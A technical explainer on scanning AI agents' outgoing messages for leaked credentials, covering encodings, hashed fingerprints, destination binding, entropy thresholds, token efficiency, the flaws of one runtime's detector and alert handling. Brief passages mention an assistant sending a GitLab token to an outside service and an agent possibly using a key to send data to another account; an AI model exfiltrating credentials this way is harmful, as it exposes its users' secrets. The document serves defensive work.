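A scanner can search for common encodings of a credential as well as the original. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so a credential's encoded form depends on where it starts within a group of three. The scanner therefore needs three Base64 versions, each without the edge characters that depend on neighbouring text. Together with the original and two hexadecimal versions, in upper and lower case, a typical key has six searchable forms. The Aho-Corasick algorithm can find all of them in one pass. A scanner can also decode the message before searching it. Gitleaks can do this for Base64, hexadecimal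 and URL encoding, but the feature is off by default. Other changes to a value need different defences.

### Fingerprints instead of plain values

If the scanner stores a list of credentials, an intruder has another copy to steal, especially if the list is on the agent's own machine. The scanner can instead store a hash of each credential, called a fingerprint. A hash is a fixed-length value that is easy to compute from a random key but impractical to reverse. The operator combines each credential with a random value, called a salt, before hashing it so that an intruder cannot use a precomputed table of hashes.

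A request doesn't mark where a credential begins, so the scanner checks every possible position with a sliding window. For a 40-character key, it hashes characters 1 to 40, then 2 to 41, and so on, and looks up each hash in its list. A 100 kB request with one byte per character contains 99,961 such windows. The estimates below assume 50 credentials and a processor core that computes two million short hashes per second.

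| Method | Work per request | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| One length, shared salt | 100,000 hashes | 0.05 seconds |
| Ten lengths, shared salt | 1 million hashes | 0.5 seconds |
| One length, a separate salt for each credential | 5 million hashes | 2.5 seconds |
| One length, shared salt, rolling checksum first | 100,000 quick updates and almost no hashes | Under 0.001 seconds |

A rolling checksum saves time because the scanner does not have to reread the whole window at each step. The scanner updates the checksum by removing the effect of the character that leaves the window and adding the effect of the one that enters. It computes the full hash only if the checksum matches a stored one. With 32-bit checksums and 50 credentials, a chance match would occur about once in 860 requests of this size.

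Storage is a minor concern. Each entry takes 46 bytes: a 32-byte hash, a 4-byte checksum, 2 bytes for the length and 8 bytes to identify the credential. All 50 credentials take 2.3 kB, or 13.8 kB if six forms of each are stored. The forms of a 40-character key have four different lengths, so the scanner has to make four rolling passes, which still take only a few milliseconds.

Fingerprints protect random keys much better than passwords that people choose. The checksum reveals at most 32 bits of a GitHub token that, by GitHub's calculation, contains 178 bits of randomness. An intruder with the fingerprints and the salt can test millions of guesses per second against a weak password. Fingerprints also add little protection if an intruder controls a proxy that decrypts TLS, since the credentials pass through it in plain text.

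### Binding each credential to its destination

A scanner has to let a GitHub token through to GitHub but stop the same token from going to a file-sharing site. It can do this with destination binding, a record of which hosts may receive each credential. With such a record, a scanner could have stopped the NordLayer assistant from sending a GitLab token to an external AI service.

The binding should also specify where in the request the credential belongs. A GitHub token is normal in the authorization header but is a leak in the text of a public issue, even though both requests go to GitHub. An AWS secret key should not appear in ordinary requests, because programs use it to sign the requests and send only the signature and the key ID. The scanner must compare full host names, since an attacker can register a domain that contains the provider's name.

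Known-value matching makes it easier to bind a secret to its host, because the runtime can record the right host along with the value. A pattern rule has to infer the host from the format, which doesn't work when Stripe and Apideck both use `sk_live_`. The scanner can also check requests to the model provider for keys that the runtime never issued, since the agent may be using one to send data to someone else's account.

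For text that the scanner can't identify with certainty, it can combine evidence about the content and the destination. grith's *DLP gate* shows a request that posts AWS's sample key ID to an unfamiliar address. The request gets 1.0 for sending data, 5.0 from the main pattern set, 5.0 from a smaller set for outbound calls and 3.5 for the unknown destination. grith blocks it with a total of 14.5. The destination makes no difference here, since the two pattern matches alone exceed the 9.0 that is enough for a block. (The example also conflicts with grith's claim that it ignores documented sample keys.)

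The combination matters more when the evidence is weak. Suppose an operator uses grith's scores, gives no points for familiar hosts and holds for review any request that scores 5.0 or more. A generic "token=" match might get 3.0, the lowest score in grith's main pattern set.

| Request | Sending data | Content | Destination | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "token=" value to a familiar host | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | Sent |
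| Ordinary text to an unknown host | 1.0 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Sent |
| "token=" value to an unknown host | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | Held |

A scanner needs to consider both content and destination, because content alone doesn't distinguish the first request from the third, and destination alone doesn't distinguish the second from the third. Adding the scores still isn't enough for known credentials, since a GitHub token gets the same total whether it is sent to GitHub or Telegram if both hosts are familiar. The scanner should check the token's binding first, allow the token only in its proper place in a request to GitHub, and use scores for text that matches no known value.

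## Flagging high-entropy tokens

Pattern rules and known-value matching both miss a credential that has no published format and did not come from the runtime, such as an in-house service's key that a user pastes into a chat. Most such keys are randomly generated, so their characters are usually more varied than those of ordinary text. Many scanners therefore score each token, or unbroken run of characters, on how evenly its characters are distributed, and flag those that reach a chosen threshold as high-entropy. The score depends on the token's length and alphabet as well as its randomness, so a threshold that seems reasonable can miss most keys of a common length.

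### Calculating entropy by hand

The usual score is Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess a character picked at random from the string. To calculate it, count each different character and divide the count by the string's length to get its share, p. Then add up one term for each different character:

H = sum of p × log₂(1/p)

The result is in bits per character. The string "aaaa" scores 0 because all its characters are the same, and "abab" scores 1 because it has two equally common characters.

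AWS's sample access key ID, AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, has 20 characters:

| Characters | Times each occurs | Share (p) | Term for each | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.15 | 0.411 | 0.41 |
| I, O, N, E | 2 | 0.10 | 0.332 | 1.33 |
| K, S, F, D, 7, X, M, P, L | 1 | 0.05 | 0.216 | 1.94 |

The subtotals add up to 3.68 bits.

Rearranging the formula shows how repeated characters lower H. If n is the string's length and c is the number of times a given character occurs, H equals log₂(n) minus the sum of c × log₂(c) over the distinct characters, divided by n. A character that occurs once adds nothing to the sum, because log₂(1) is 0. In the sample key, the four pairs add 2 each and the three A's add 4.75, so H is 4.32 − 12.75/20, or 3.68 as before.

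### Two ceilings

A string of n characters can have an entropy score of at most log₂(n), because repeated characters lower the score. The maximum is 4.32 bits for 20 characters and 5 bits for 32. A string drawn from an alphabet of k characters can also score at most log₂(k), however long it is. This limits hexadecimal keys, which use 16 digits, to 4 bits and Base64 keys, which use 64 characters, to 6.

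A threshold above either ceiling rules out every string of that length or alphabet. Gitleaks' rule for generic credentials is an example. According to Rice, in *Rare Not Random*, it accepts values of 10 to 150 characters and then discards those that score below 3.5 bits. A string needs at least 12 different characters to reach 3.5, so the rule can never report a value of 10 or 11 characters, even though its pattern allows them. Many passwords are that short. (Zach Rice, who created both Gitleaks and Betterleaks, works at the security company Aikido.)

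The formula also ignores character order. The first 24 letters of the alphabet, in order, score 4.58 bits, the maximum for any 24-character string.

### What a random key scores

A real random key usually scores below both ceilings because some characters repeat by chance. The average score follows from the second version of the formula. In a random string of n characters, the character at any given position matches each of the other n − 1 characters with probability 1/k. It therefore occurs 1 + B times, where B is the number of matches and has a binomial distribution. The average entropy is log₂(n) minus the average of log₂(1 + B).

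In a random 24-character base 62 key (capital letters, small letters and digits), the character at a given position has a 68.8% chance of matching no other character in the key, a 25.9% chance of matching one, a 4.7% chance of matching two and a 0.6% chance of matching three or more. The average penalty for repeats is then 0.259 × 1 + 0.047 × 1.585, plus about 0.012 for the rarer cases, or 0.345 bits. Subtracting that from 4.585, the maximum for 24 characters, gives an average entropy of 4.24 bits per character.

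The same calculation gives these averages for other lengths and alphabets:

| Length | Ceiling from length | Hexadecimal (16) | Capitals and digits (36) | Base 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.32 | 3.36 | 3.84 | 4.03 |
| 24 | 4.58 | 3.47 | 4.02 | 4.24 |
| 32 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 4.27 | 4.55 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 3.70 | 4.44 | 4.76 |

These scores are a poor measure of how hard a key is to guess. A random 24-character base-62 key has about 143 bits of randomness, or 5.95 bits per character. Its measured entropy is lower only because 24 characters are too few to show how evenly the generator uses the 62 possible characters.

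### The early repository scanners

truffleHog, one of the first tools to search old versions of code for credentials, began with an entropy check. Its creator, Dylan Ayrey, told Help Net Security (*TruffleHog*) that he wrote it in 2016 as a research tool because he suspected that Git history contained many credentials. The program went through every change on every branch. According to Darknet (2019), it calculated the entropy of each run of more than 20 characters from the base64 or hexadecimal alphabet. Later versions added pattern rules and an option to turn the entropy check off.

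The two alphabets need separate thresholds because their maximum entropies differ. A similar scanner on PyPI, the Python package index, has a setting for each, with a default of 4.5 bits for base64. That default suits AWS's 40-character secret access keys, which average about 4.78 bits if their characters are random. It works less well for short keys, because a string needs at least 23 characters to reach 4.5 bits. A scanner that applies this threshold to every run longer than 20 characters checks runs of 21 and 22 characters but can never flag them.

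PyPI's *tartufo is a tool for scanning git repositories for secrets/passwords/high-entropy data* describes a descendant of truffleHog with a simpler entropy setting. The setting runs from 0 ("totally nonrandom") to 100 ("totally random"), with a default of 75. If 100 represents the maximum entropy for each alphabet, 75 would mean 4.5 bits per character for base64 and 3 for hexadecimal. A hexadecimal threshold of 3 would catch nearly all random hexadecimal keys, but also nearly all commit hashes, which are just as random.

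Ayrey moved away from relying on entropy. In *Introducing TruffleHog v3*, he writes that the original was a great research tool but fell short in many ways (Ayrey, 2022). Version 3 contacts the provider to check whether each key it finds works. This is a good way to remove false alarms about known kinds of key, but it can't help with an in-house key whose issuer the scanner doesn't know.

### How Revka's detector works

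Agent programs have revived the entropy check for outbound text. Revka, an open-source agent runtime, publishes the source of its detector in a file called leak_detector.rs. Version 2026.6.12 first applies pattern rules to the outgoing message and then looks for high-entropy tokens:

1. It removes web addresses that begin with http:// or https://, and media markers, which are tags that name an image or other file to attach.
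2. It splits the remaining text at every character other than a letter, a digit, an underscore, a hyphen, a plus sign or a slash.
3. It discards any run shorter than 24 characters.
4. It calculates the Shannon entropy of each remaining run and compares it with a threshold of 3.5 + 1.25 × sensitivity. Sensitivity is a setting from 0 to 1, and its default of 0.7 gives a threshold of 4.375 bits.
5. If the run reaches the threshold and contains at least one letter and one digit, the detector reports it and replaces it with a placeholder.

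The last condition excludes long words, hyphenated phrases and long numbers. The first step exists because web addresses and file paths often score as random in an entropy check. Slashes count as part of a run, so a whole path can form one long token. A code comment links the exception for media markers to a numbered bug report about this problem.

Skipping web addresses makes sense for chat replies, which often contain links. It would be a poor choice for scanning web requests, because the address itself can contain a key. The pattern rules still search the full text, but they only help if the key has a known format or a name beside it that suggests a secret. An operator who reuses this detector at an egress proxy should split addresses into their parts and check each value.

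The second step can also miss strong passwords. Several punctuation marks split a password into runs shorter than 24 characters, and the detector doesn't calculate the entropy of runs that short.

Revka's file credits the detector to another project, RustyClaw. ZeroClaw and gloamy give the same credit and describe their detectors in the same words, but they may not have the same entropy check. A feature list for ZeroClaw's detector includes API keys, private keys, JWTs and database addresses, but no entropy check. ZeroClaw's *Enject-Inspired Hardening Notes* (2026) give the same default sensitivity of 0.7 and do not mention entropy either. The figures that follow therefore apply only to Revka.

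### What the default threshold catches

These figures follow from the published formula, assuming a key's characters are random and independent. None of them comes from Revka's developers.

A random 24-character base-62 key averages 4.24 bits, which is below the default threshold of 4.375. To reach the threshold, it can have very few repeats:

| Repeats in the key | Entropy | Share of random keys | Reaches 4.375? |
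|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58 | 0.58% | Yes |
| One character twice | 4.50 | 4.09% | Yes |
| Two characters twice each | 4.42 | 11.81% | Yes |
| One character three times | 4.39 | 0.75% | Yes |
| Any other combination | 4.33 or less | 82.77% | No |

The first four rows add up to 17.2%. Requiring a letter and a digit lowers this by about 0.1 percentage points, so the detector flags about 17% of these keys. It misses the other 83% unless a pattern rule matches them.

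The detector works much better on 32-character keys, which average 4.55 bits of entropy. It flags about 90% of them, so a developer who tested it only at that length would have no reason to suspect the problem at 24 characters.

Revka's own tests make detection look even easier. They use the string aB3xK9mW2pQ7vL4nR8sT1yU6hD0jF5cG, which has 32 different characters and so scores exactly 5 bits. Only about one random 32-character key in 19,000 has no repeats. A more useful test would generate several thousand keys of each length and record the share that the detector flags.

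At the default setting, the detector never flags a hexadecimal key of any length, because hexadecimal text can score at most 4 bits. Many services issue such keys. The detector doesn't flag UUIDs either, because Revka treats a UUID as one run of 36 characters, which can score at most 4.06 bits even with its four hyphens. Missing these strings prevents many false alarms about commit hashes and request numbers, but nothing in the code or its comments suggests that the developers intended it.

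Some harmless strings score higher than real keys. One of Revka's tests uses an image path with this run in it:

`revka/workspace/skills/image-gen/images/20260324_135911`

The run has 55 characters and scores 4.45 bits, more than the average random 24-character key. In the test it sits inside a media marker, which the detector skips. If an agent wrote the same path in an ordinary sentence, perhaps to tell the user where it had saved the image, Revka would replace most of it with a placeholder. A longer string can contain more distinct characters, so long paths and identifiers can exceed the threshold without being random. A line of code that lists the lowercase letters and the ten digits scores 5.17 bits, and Revka would flag it at every setting.

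### A sensitivity setting that works backwards

In Revka's entropy check, a higher sensitivity makes the detector flag fewer runs, because the formula adds 1.25 × sensitivity to the score that a run must reach. The code comments incorrectly describe a higher sensitivity as more aggressive for this check.

The same setting controls the generic rules that look for "password", "secret" or "token" followed by a value. These rules work only when sensitivity is above 0.5, which is the direction that an operator would expect. Changing the setting therefore strengthens one part of the detector and weakens another:

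| Sensitivity | Entropy threshold | Random 24-character keys flagged | Generic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.875 | Over 97% | Off |
| 0.51 | 4.138 | About 73% | On |
| 0.7 (default) | 4.375 | About 17% | On |
| 1.0 | 4.75 | None | On |

An operator who raised sensitivity to 1 to catch more leaks would disable the entropy check for runs shorter than 27 characters, because they cannot reach the 4.75-bit threshold. The detector would flag only about 8% of random keys even at 32 characters.

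One of Revka's unit tests, low_sensitivity_raises_entropy_threshold, covers this setting but cannot detect that the formula is reversed. Its comment gives 3.875 as the higher threshold at a sensitivity of 0.3, although the default threshold is 4.375. The test checks that the detector ignores "ab12" repeated eight times. That string scores 2 bits, and the threshold never falls below 3.5, so the test passes whether or not the formula is reversed. Running the test at sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.7 with a string that scores about 4.1 bits would have exposed the error.

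Lowering the setting makes the scanner flag more in both Tartufo and Revka, but Tartufo documents this. Revka could instead keep its comments and change the formula to 3.5 + 1.25 × (1 − sensitivity). The default sensitivity would then give a threshold of 3.875 and catch nearly all random 24-character base-62 keys, with the generic rules still on.

That correction would also cause more false alarms. A Git branch named feature/update-login-page-2026 has 30 characters and scores 3.99 bits. The detector would mask it at a threshold of 3.875, although it consists only of words and a year. Many random 24-character keys have about the same score, so no threshold can separate them from names like this one. Until the developers change the formula, setting sensitivity to 0.51 is a reasonable compromise for an operator who can't edit the code. It keeps the generic rules and catches most 24-character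 keys without masking the branch name.

### Adjusting the check to the alphabet and context

Other detectors combine entropy with further conditions. KeyClaw's optional entropy check covers tokens with at least 20 characters and 3.5 bits of entropy, but skips all-lowercase ones. An average 32-character hexadecimal key scores 3.61 and exceeds that threshold, but so does an average commit hash. KeyClaw can tolerate more false alarms than a chat filter because it restores the original text in the provider's response. The model still has to work without the masked value, which could matter if the user asked about that commit. KeyClaw's *Supported Secret Patterns* lists the entropy stage after the pattern rules, followed by a local allowlist that operators can use to stop repeated false alarms about the same string.

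Another approach is to treat hexadecimal separately. zeptoclaw has a rule that matches any run of 64 or more hexadecimal digits, regardless of entropy. The rule only issues a warning, which is sensible because common file checksums also have 64 hexadecimal digits. It doesn't catch keys of 32 or 40 digits.

A detector can also look at the words near a candidate. The Rust module secret_gate.rs, on docs.rs, checks the entropy of runs of 24 or more characters only if a trigger word appears nearby. This should prevent many false alarms about paths and identifiers, but it misses keys that appear without a trigger word. It also lets every purely hexadecimal string through.

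Setting a very high threshold for text without such a trigger word can miss real keys. An old version of another detector on docs.rs requires at least 30 characters and 5.5 bits per character in that case. A string needs at least 46 different characters to reach 5.5 bits, so no string of 30 to 45 characters can qualify, and a random 64-character base64 key averages only 5.18. A comment in the detector's code gives a range of 5.0 to 6.5 bits for real API keys. That range is plausible for the randomness of the generator, but far too high for the entropy that a program measures in a single key. The same confusion may explain why Revka's formula starts from thresholds that short keys rarely reach.

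A better entropy check would first identify a token's alphabet, then set the threshold based on the average entropy of random strings with that alphabet and length. For 24-character tokens, the threshold could be a little below 4.24 for base 62 and a little below 3.47 for hexadecimal. This would catch keys that a single threshold misses because of their length or alphabet. It still would not distinguish a key from a long branch name, because entropy depends on how often each character appears, not on whether the characters form words.

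### Token efficiency

Rice proposes measuring how rare a string is instead of how evenly its characters are spread. His method uses a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. These pieces are also called tokens, but "pieces" avoids confusion with access tokens and high-entropy tokens.

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a large body of text. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece, which it adds to the vocabulary. Common words end up as single pieces, as "password", "github" and "function" do in the vocabulary that Rice uses. A particular random key probably never appeared in the text, so the tokenizer splits it into many short pieces.

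Token efficiency is the length of a string divided by the number of pieces:

token efficiency = characters ÷ pieces

A low value suggests a random string. The piece counts in this table come from Rice's examples, and the entropy values follow from the formula for H:

| String | Characters | Entropy | Pieces | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookingatcomputer | 17 | 3.69 | 3 | 5.7 |
| kj2h3f2fuaafewa | 15 | 3.14 | 11 | 1.4 |
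| mcjrx4 | 6 | 2.58 | 4 | 1.5 |
| ghp_xK7mP9qL2wR5nT3vJ8fY | 24 | 4.58 | 22 | 1.1 |

Token efficiency's advantage is clearest in the first two rows, where entropy ranks three ordinary words above a random-looking string. Gitleaks' entropy threshold of 3.5 would therefore keep the words and discard the likely credential. Token efficiency separates the two widely and correctly ranks the random-looking string as more likely to be a secret. Shuffling the letters of "lookingatcomputer" would leave its entropy at 3.69, but the tokenizer would need more tokens to encode it because the string would no longer contain familiar words.

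The third row is a weak password with no repeated characters. Its entropy of 2.58 bits is the maximum for six characters, so no six-character string can exceed a threshold of 3.5. Token efficiency can be low even for a very short string, because pieces can be as short as one byte.

Rice suggests treating a candidate as a credential if it averages fewer than 2.5 characters per piece. In his own test on labelled strings from real repositories, this rule kept 98.6% of the real credentials, compared with 70.4% for an entropy threshold of 3.5. Cankurt (2026) points out in *Betterleaks* that nobody has independently reproduced the result.

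### How Betterleaks applies it

Betterleaks first uses a pattern rule to capture a candidate, such as the value after a name like "api_key". The filter then removes line breaks from candidates shorter than 20 characters. Next, it rejects any candidate that contains a listed word of five letters or more, or that averages 2.5 or more characters per piece. The limit drops to 2.1 for a candidate shorter than 12 characters that contains a three- or four-letter word.

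Rice's best configuration used both token efficiency and entropy, with a low entropy minimum on the generic rule. Removing that minimum added about 700 false alarms in his test. The two measures are useful together because some strings that break into short pieces are repetitive, and so have low entropy. Aikido's launch announcement for Betterleaks, however, presents token efficiency as a replacement for entropy.

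Computing token efficiency adds little time. Rice measured an average of 11.75 microseconds per string, compared with 4.55 for entropy. Checking the token efficiency of a thousand candidates in an outgoing request would therefore take about 12 milliseconds, far less than a model usually needs to respond.

Using the method in an agent's outbound scanner is harder than using it in Betterleaks. Rice tested it on strings that had already been picked out by labels, where a name beside the value often suggests a credential, but did not test whether it can find credentials in open text. An agent's messages also contain abbreviations, encoded images and text in many languages. Text in languages that were rare in the tokenizer's training data also tends to break into short pieces, so a scanner that applied the 2.5 limit to every run of characters would probably flag some ordinary words. A minimum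 length of 20 or 24 characters would avoid many of these errors, but the scanner would miss short passwords unless a context rule captured them first.

The simplest change for Revka would be to lower the entropy threshold and then apply token efficiency to the runs that pass. The branch name and the image path are mostly common words, so they would probably exceed 2.5 characters per piece and not be masked. A random 24-character key would almost certainly fall below 2.5.

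Measuring token efficiency does not stop a scanner from flagging harmless random strings. Cankurt claims that UUIDs compress well under the tokenizer, which would let a scanner ignore them. Rice does not make this claim, and one of his examples suggests the opposite: a short hexadecimal string breaks into 10 pieces of about 1.5 characters each. There is no reason to expect the tokenizer to compress a random commit hash better than a random key. A scanner still needs exceptions for these formats, or evidence from the destination and nearby words.

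Rice's method can miss passwords that people choose. He gives "password123" and "chibearsfan123" as examples that it classifies badly, because they consist of common words and the tokenizer encodes them in few tokens. It misses passphrases made of several words for the same reason. The five-letter word rule can also discard a stronger password that includes one ordinary word among random characters.

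Even some generated credentials may have high entropy when measured by character but low entropy when measured by token. *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, a study of why code models memorise credentials, identifies some credentials with this pattern. The study does not test scanners, and its measure differs from Rice's count of pieces, but its finding is a reason to check token efficiency against the kinds of key an operator uses. If the runtime issued the key, known-value matching is more reliable than either measure.

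## Setting thresholds and deciding what an alert does

Lowering an entropy threshold or loosening a pattern rule catches more credentials, but it also flags more harmless text. To choose a setting, an operator needs to know how often the scanner misses credentials and how often it flags harmless text in the agent's own traffic, and how much harm each mistake does.

### Why most alerts can be false

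Recall is the share of credential-containing messages that the scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of messages without a credential that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that contain a credential, so it depends on how common credentials are in the traffic as well as on the scanner.

Suppose an organisation's agents send 100,000 messages a day, 20 of which contain a credential. The scanner has 90% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

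| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a credential | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 500 | 99,480 | 99,980 |
| All messages | 518 | 99,482 | 100,000 |

Precision is 18/518, or about 3.5%. A reviewer would open 29 alerts for each real leak, and reviewing the day's alerts at two minutes each would take 17 hours. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this scanner classifies 99.5% of messages correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.98%.

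If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the share of messages with a credential, then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is only 0.0002, so the false-positive rate matters far more to precision than recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision from 3.5% to 3.8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 26%.

Precision can also fall when another defence reduces the number of real leaks. The ZeroClaw change of February 2026 that Polymech mirrors stops the agent's file tools from reading .env files and private keys by default. If a measure like that cut the example's 20 leaks a day to 5, the same scanner would produce four or five true alerts and 500 false ones, and its precision would drop below 1%. An operator who judged the scanner by precision alone would wrongly conclude that it had got worse.

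A practical way to set a threshold is to start from the number of alerts staff can review. If they can review 50 a day and expect 18 real ones, they can handle 32 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.03%. The operator then adjusts the rules until the rate on recorded traffic is no higher than that, and checks the remaining recall.

### Checking flagged messages a second time

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Because it runs on 518 messages instead of 100,000, it can be much slower and more expensive than the first scan. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real leaks and dismisses 95% of the false alarms:

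| Setup | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 18 | 500 | 3.5% | 2 |
| One scan, false-positive rate cut to 0.05% | 18 | 50 | 26% | 2 |
| One scan, then a second check | 17 | 25 | About 40% | 3 |

The second check can't recover leaks that the first scan missed, and it wrongly rejects a few of those it receives, so overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%. The first scan should therefore be the more permissive of the two.

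The 95% figures are close to a published result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, describe a system in which agents based on GPT-4o review strings that a pattern scanner has flagged. The agents consider the string itself, the text around it and, if necessary, how the rest of the project uses it. On 97 labelled candidates, the system reached a precision of 96.36% and a recall of 94.64%. Those percentages correspond to 53 real credentials confirmed, 3 missed and 2 false alarms accepted. (That makes 56 real credentials, although the paper gives 57.)

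Such a system's precision in production could be well below 96%. At similar error rates, precision in the example is only about 40%, because just 3.5% of its alerts are real, compared with more than half of the candidates in the test.

Wang and colleagues put the cost of analysing all 97 repositories at $2.21, or 2.3 cents each. At that price, checking the example's 518 alerts would cost about $12 a day, while checking all 100,000 messages would cost about $2,300.

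The second check helps only if it uses evidence that the first scan did not. Recalculating the entropy adds nothing, but a checksum, a list of known values or the destination can settle many cases. *Introducing Agentic Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that similarly separates detection, verification and context analysis when it searches e-mails, chat logs and screenshots.

If the second check uses a model on an outside server, the scanner itself sends out the suspected credential. Using a local model avoids this, and so does replacing the value with a description of its format before sending the request. The proxy also has to hold the message until the result arrives. Since an attacker may have written part of that message, the model's result shouldn't override a known-value match.

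### Harmless text that looks like a credential

Wang and colleagues also ran TruffleHog on 842,771 repositories from GitHub, GitLab and Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting service. It reported about 4.4 million findings. Two annotators reviewed a random sample of 2,000, with a third settling disagreements, and judged fewer than 3.4% to be real leaks. Most of the others were default values, placeholders, debugging information or repetitive strings.

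Two rules, for GitHub and GitLab tokens, produced 72.4% of the findings, many of which were commit hashes or default configuration files. Because a few rules can produce most of the findings, it is worth counting false alarms by rule before changing a general threshold. If two rules caused 72.4% of the 500 false alarms in the example, tightening them could reduce the total to 138 and raise precision to 11.5%, as long as they still caught the real tokens.

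Agents send many strings of this kind:

| Harmless text | Where it appears | Why a scanner flags it | Safer exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit hashes and file checksums | Git commands, build output, package lists | They resemble hexadecimal keys | Exempt where nearby text identifies a hash |
| UUIDs | Request, session and record numbers | Some services use UUIDs as keys | Exempt unless a credential name is beside the value |
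| Signed web addresses | Links to private files | They contain a long signature | Allow only to the intended recipient |
| Encoded images | Screenshots and attachments | Their Base64 text scores close to 6 bits | Decode, confirm the file type, scan any text inside |
| Placeholders | Documentation and sample settings | They have the right format | Compare with documented samples |
| Ordinary names in code | Package and variable names | They share a prefix or keyword | Require the complete format |

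A signed link is a special case because anyone who holds it can usually open the file until the link expires. The user may have asked the agent to share that file, so the scanner has to check the recipient. AWS's signed links also contain an access key ID, so a rule for those IDs can match a link that is working as intended.

Exceptions for ordinary names can be very specific. The docs.rs module secret_gate.rs exempts "sk-learn" and "sk-image", which begin like an OpenAI key. It also leaves "token" out of its list of trigger words, because agents often write names like token_count.

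### What scanners achieved in tests

In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) tested nine scanners on the JavaScript that deployed web applications send to browsers. The JavaScript came from an authorised security assessment of about 2,000 web assets in one organisation, 113 of which exposed live credentials. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted candidate credentials from those applications without seeing any scanner's rules or results. GPT-5.5 then classified the 247 candidates independently and agreed on 207. After human review and manual additions, the benchmark contained 194 distinct credentials.

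| Scanner | Credentials found | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 24 | 77.8% | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 | 36.6% | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 | 32.5% | 4.3% |
| JSluice | 62 | 89 | 32.0% | 41.1% |
| Titus | 40 | 11 | 20.6% | 78.4% |
| JSMiner | 12 | 6 | 6.2% | 66.7% |
| Nuclei | 7 | 0 | 3.6% | 100% |
| Sensitive Discoverer | 7 | 8 | 3.6% | 46.7% |
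| Cariddi | 2 | 0 | 1.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (reference) | 166 | 30 | 85.6% | 84.7% |

The Claude Opus result is only a reference, because the model helped create the list of correct answers. Gorijala also developed SecretSifter, the best-performing scanner, and discloses this. To offset the conflict of interest, he gave four of the competing tools six extra rules for the benchmark's most common credential types. On a subset of 129 credentials, these raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%. This may be the most useful result for someone building a scanner, since six rules for the right formats made more difference than the choice among most of the tools.

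SecretSifter has 151 detections in the paper's headline totals but 189 in the breakdown by credential type. Gorijala explains that some credentials have more than one type label. But the sizes of the eight types add up to 194, so SecretSifter missed only five according to the breakdown, while the paper reports 27 credentials that none of the nine scanners found. The order of the scanners is probably still right, but the exact recall figures are less certain.

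Most of SecretFinder's 1,402 false positives came from general patterns for UUIDs, hexadecimal strings and Base64, which matched build fingerprints, file hashes and the names of page elements. But exempting all hexadecimal strings would have been a mistake, because the benchmark includes 54 subscription keys for Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway for online services, and each is 32 hexadecimal characters long. A scanner that exempts hexadecimal text from its entropy check, as secret_gate.rs does, would need a separate rule to catch these keys. That rule could use the name of the header or variable beside the value as evidence.

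TruffleHog's precision was 89.9% in this test and below 3.4% in the sample that Wang and colleagues reviewed, but the two tests used different rules and material. Gorijala attributes the few false positives in his test to TruffleHog's built-in entropy and verification checks, and expects far more without them. His test also included only applications known to contain credentials. Scanning the other 1,900 or so applications could have added false alarms but few correct detections, so precision across the whole organisation would probably have been lower.

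Researchers have been comparing repository scanners for longer. Basak and colleagues ran nine tools, including GitHub's scanner, Gitleaks, SpectralOps and TruffleHog, on SecretBench, a labelled collection of strings from real repositories. Their peer-reviewed study measured precision and recall and identified the main causes of false positives and false negatives. The results don't predict performance on outbound messages, where escaped characters and JSON change the text around a key.

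Rice reports 98.6% recall for token efficiency, the highest figure in common use, and 70.4% for an entropy threshold. Precision was 57.3% for token efficiency and 21.1% for entropy. The token-efficiency filter missed 149 credentials, which implies that the test set had roughly 10,600. Because the test used labelled strings, 98.6% is the recall of the filter alone, not of a complete scanner. If pattern rules first captured 60% of the credentials, passing their matches through this filter would give an overall recall of about 59%.

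None of these tests used recorded agent traffic. They can help an operator choose which rules to try, but the operator can only find out how many alerts those rules will produce by testing them locally.

### Log, ask, redact, block or revoke

When a rule for sensitive information matches, Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* can record the match, block the request with a set message, or anonymise the text. An agent program can also ask a person to decide. Revoking the credential is a separate step that stops every copy from working.

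| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Cost if the alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Time to review the record | The credential has already left |
| Ask | The agent waits and someone loses time | A tired or hurried person may approve the leak |
| Redact | The recipient gets damaged text, perhaps without knowing it | Any part that the rule didn't match still leaves |
| Block | The message or task stops | The task stops, and the credential stays on the machine |
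| Revoke | A working service may go down | The service needs a new credential, but stolen copies stop working |

If each false block costs about $5 of someone's time, the 500 in the example cost $2,500 a day. The scanner stops 18 leaks a day, so blocking is worth the disruption if the average leak would have cost more than about $139. Use of METR's stolen key consumed about $600,000 in credits, but many accidental leaks probably cost nothing, and few operators know their own average.

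The calculation also omits how false alarms affect the people who receive them. Gorijala argues that users disable a scanner that produces hundreds of false positives, which reduces its recall to zero.

Matching the response to the evidence makes more sense than treating every alert the same way. A known secret on its way to the wrong host is almost certainly a leak, so the scanner should block it. The scanner should also block a GitHub token with a valid checksum unless it is going to GitHub in the proper header. For a string flagged only for its entropy, it may be enough to log the alert if the destination is familiar and ask the user if it isn't.

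Asking the user for approval works only if the questions are rare and specific. Under ZeroClaw's February change, someone who approves a tool for a chat session isn't asked about that tool again during the session. This reduces interruptions, but an approval to send a credential should cover only one credential, one destination and one request. The question should name the credential without showing its value.

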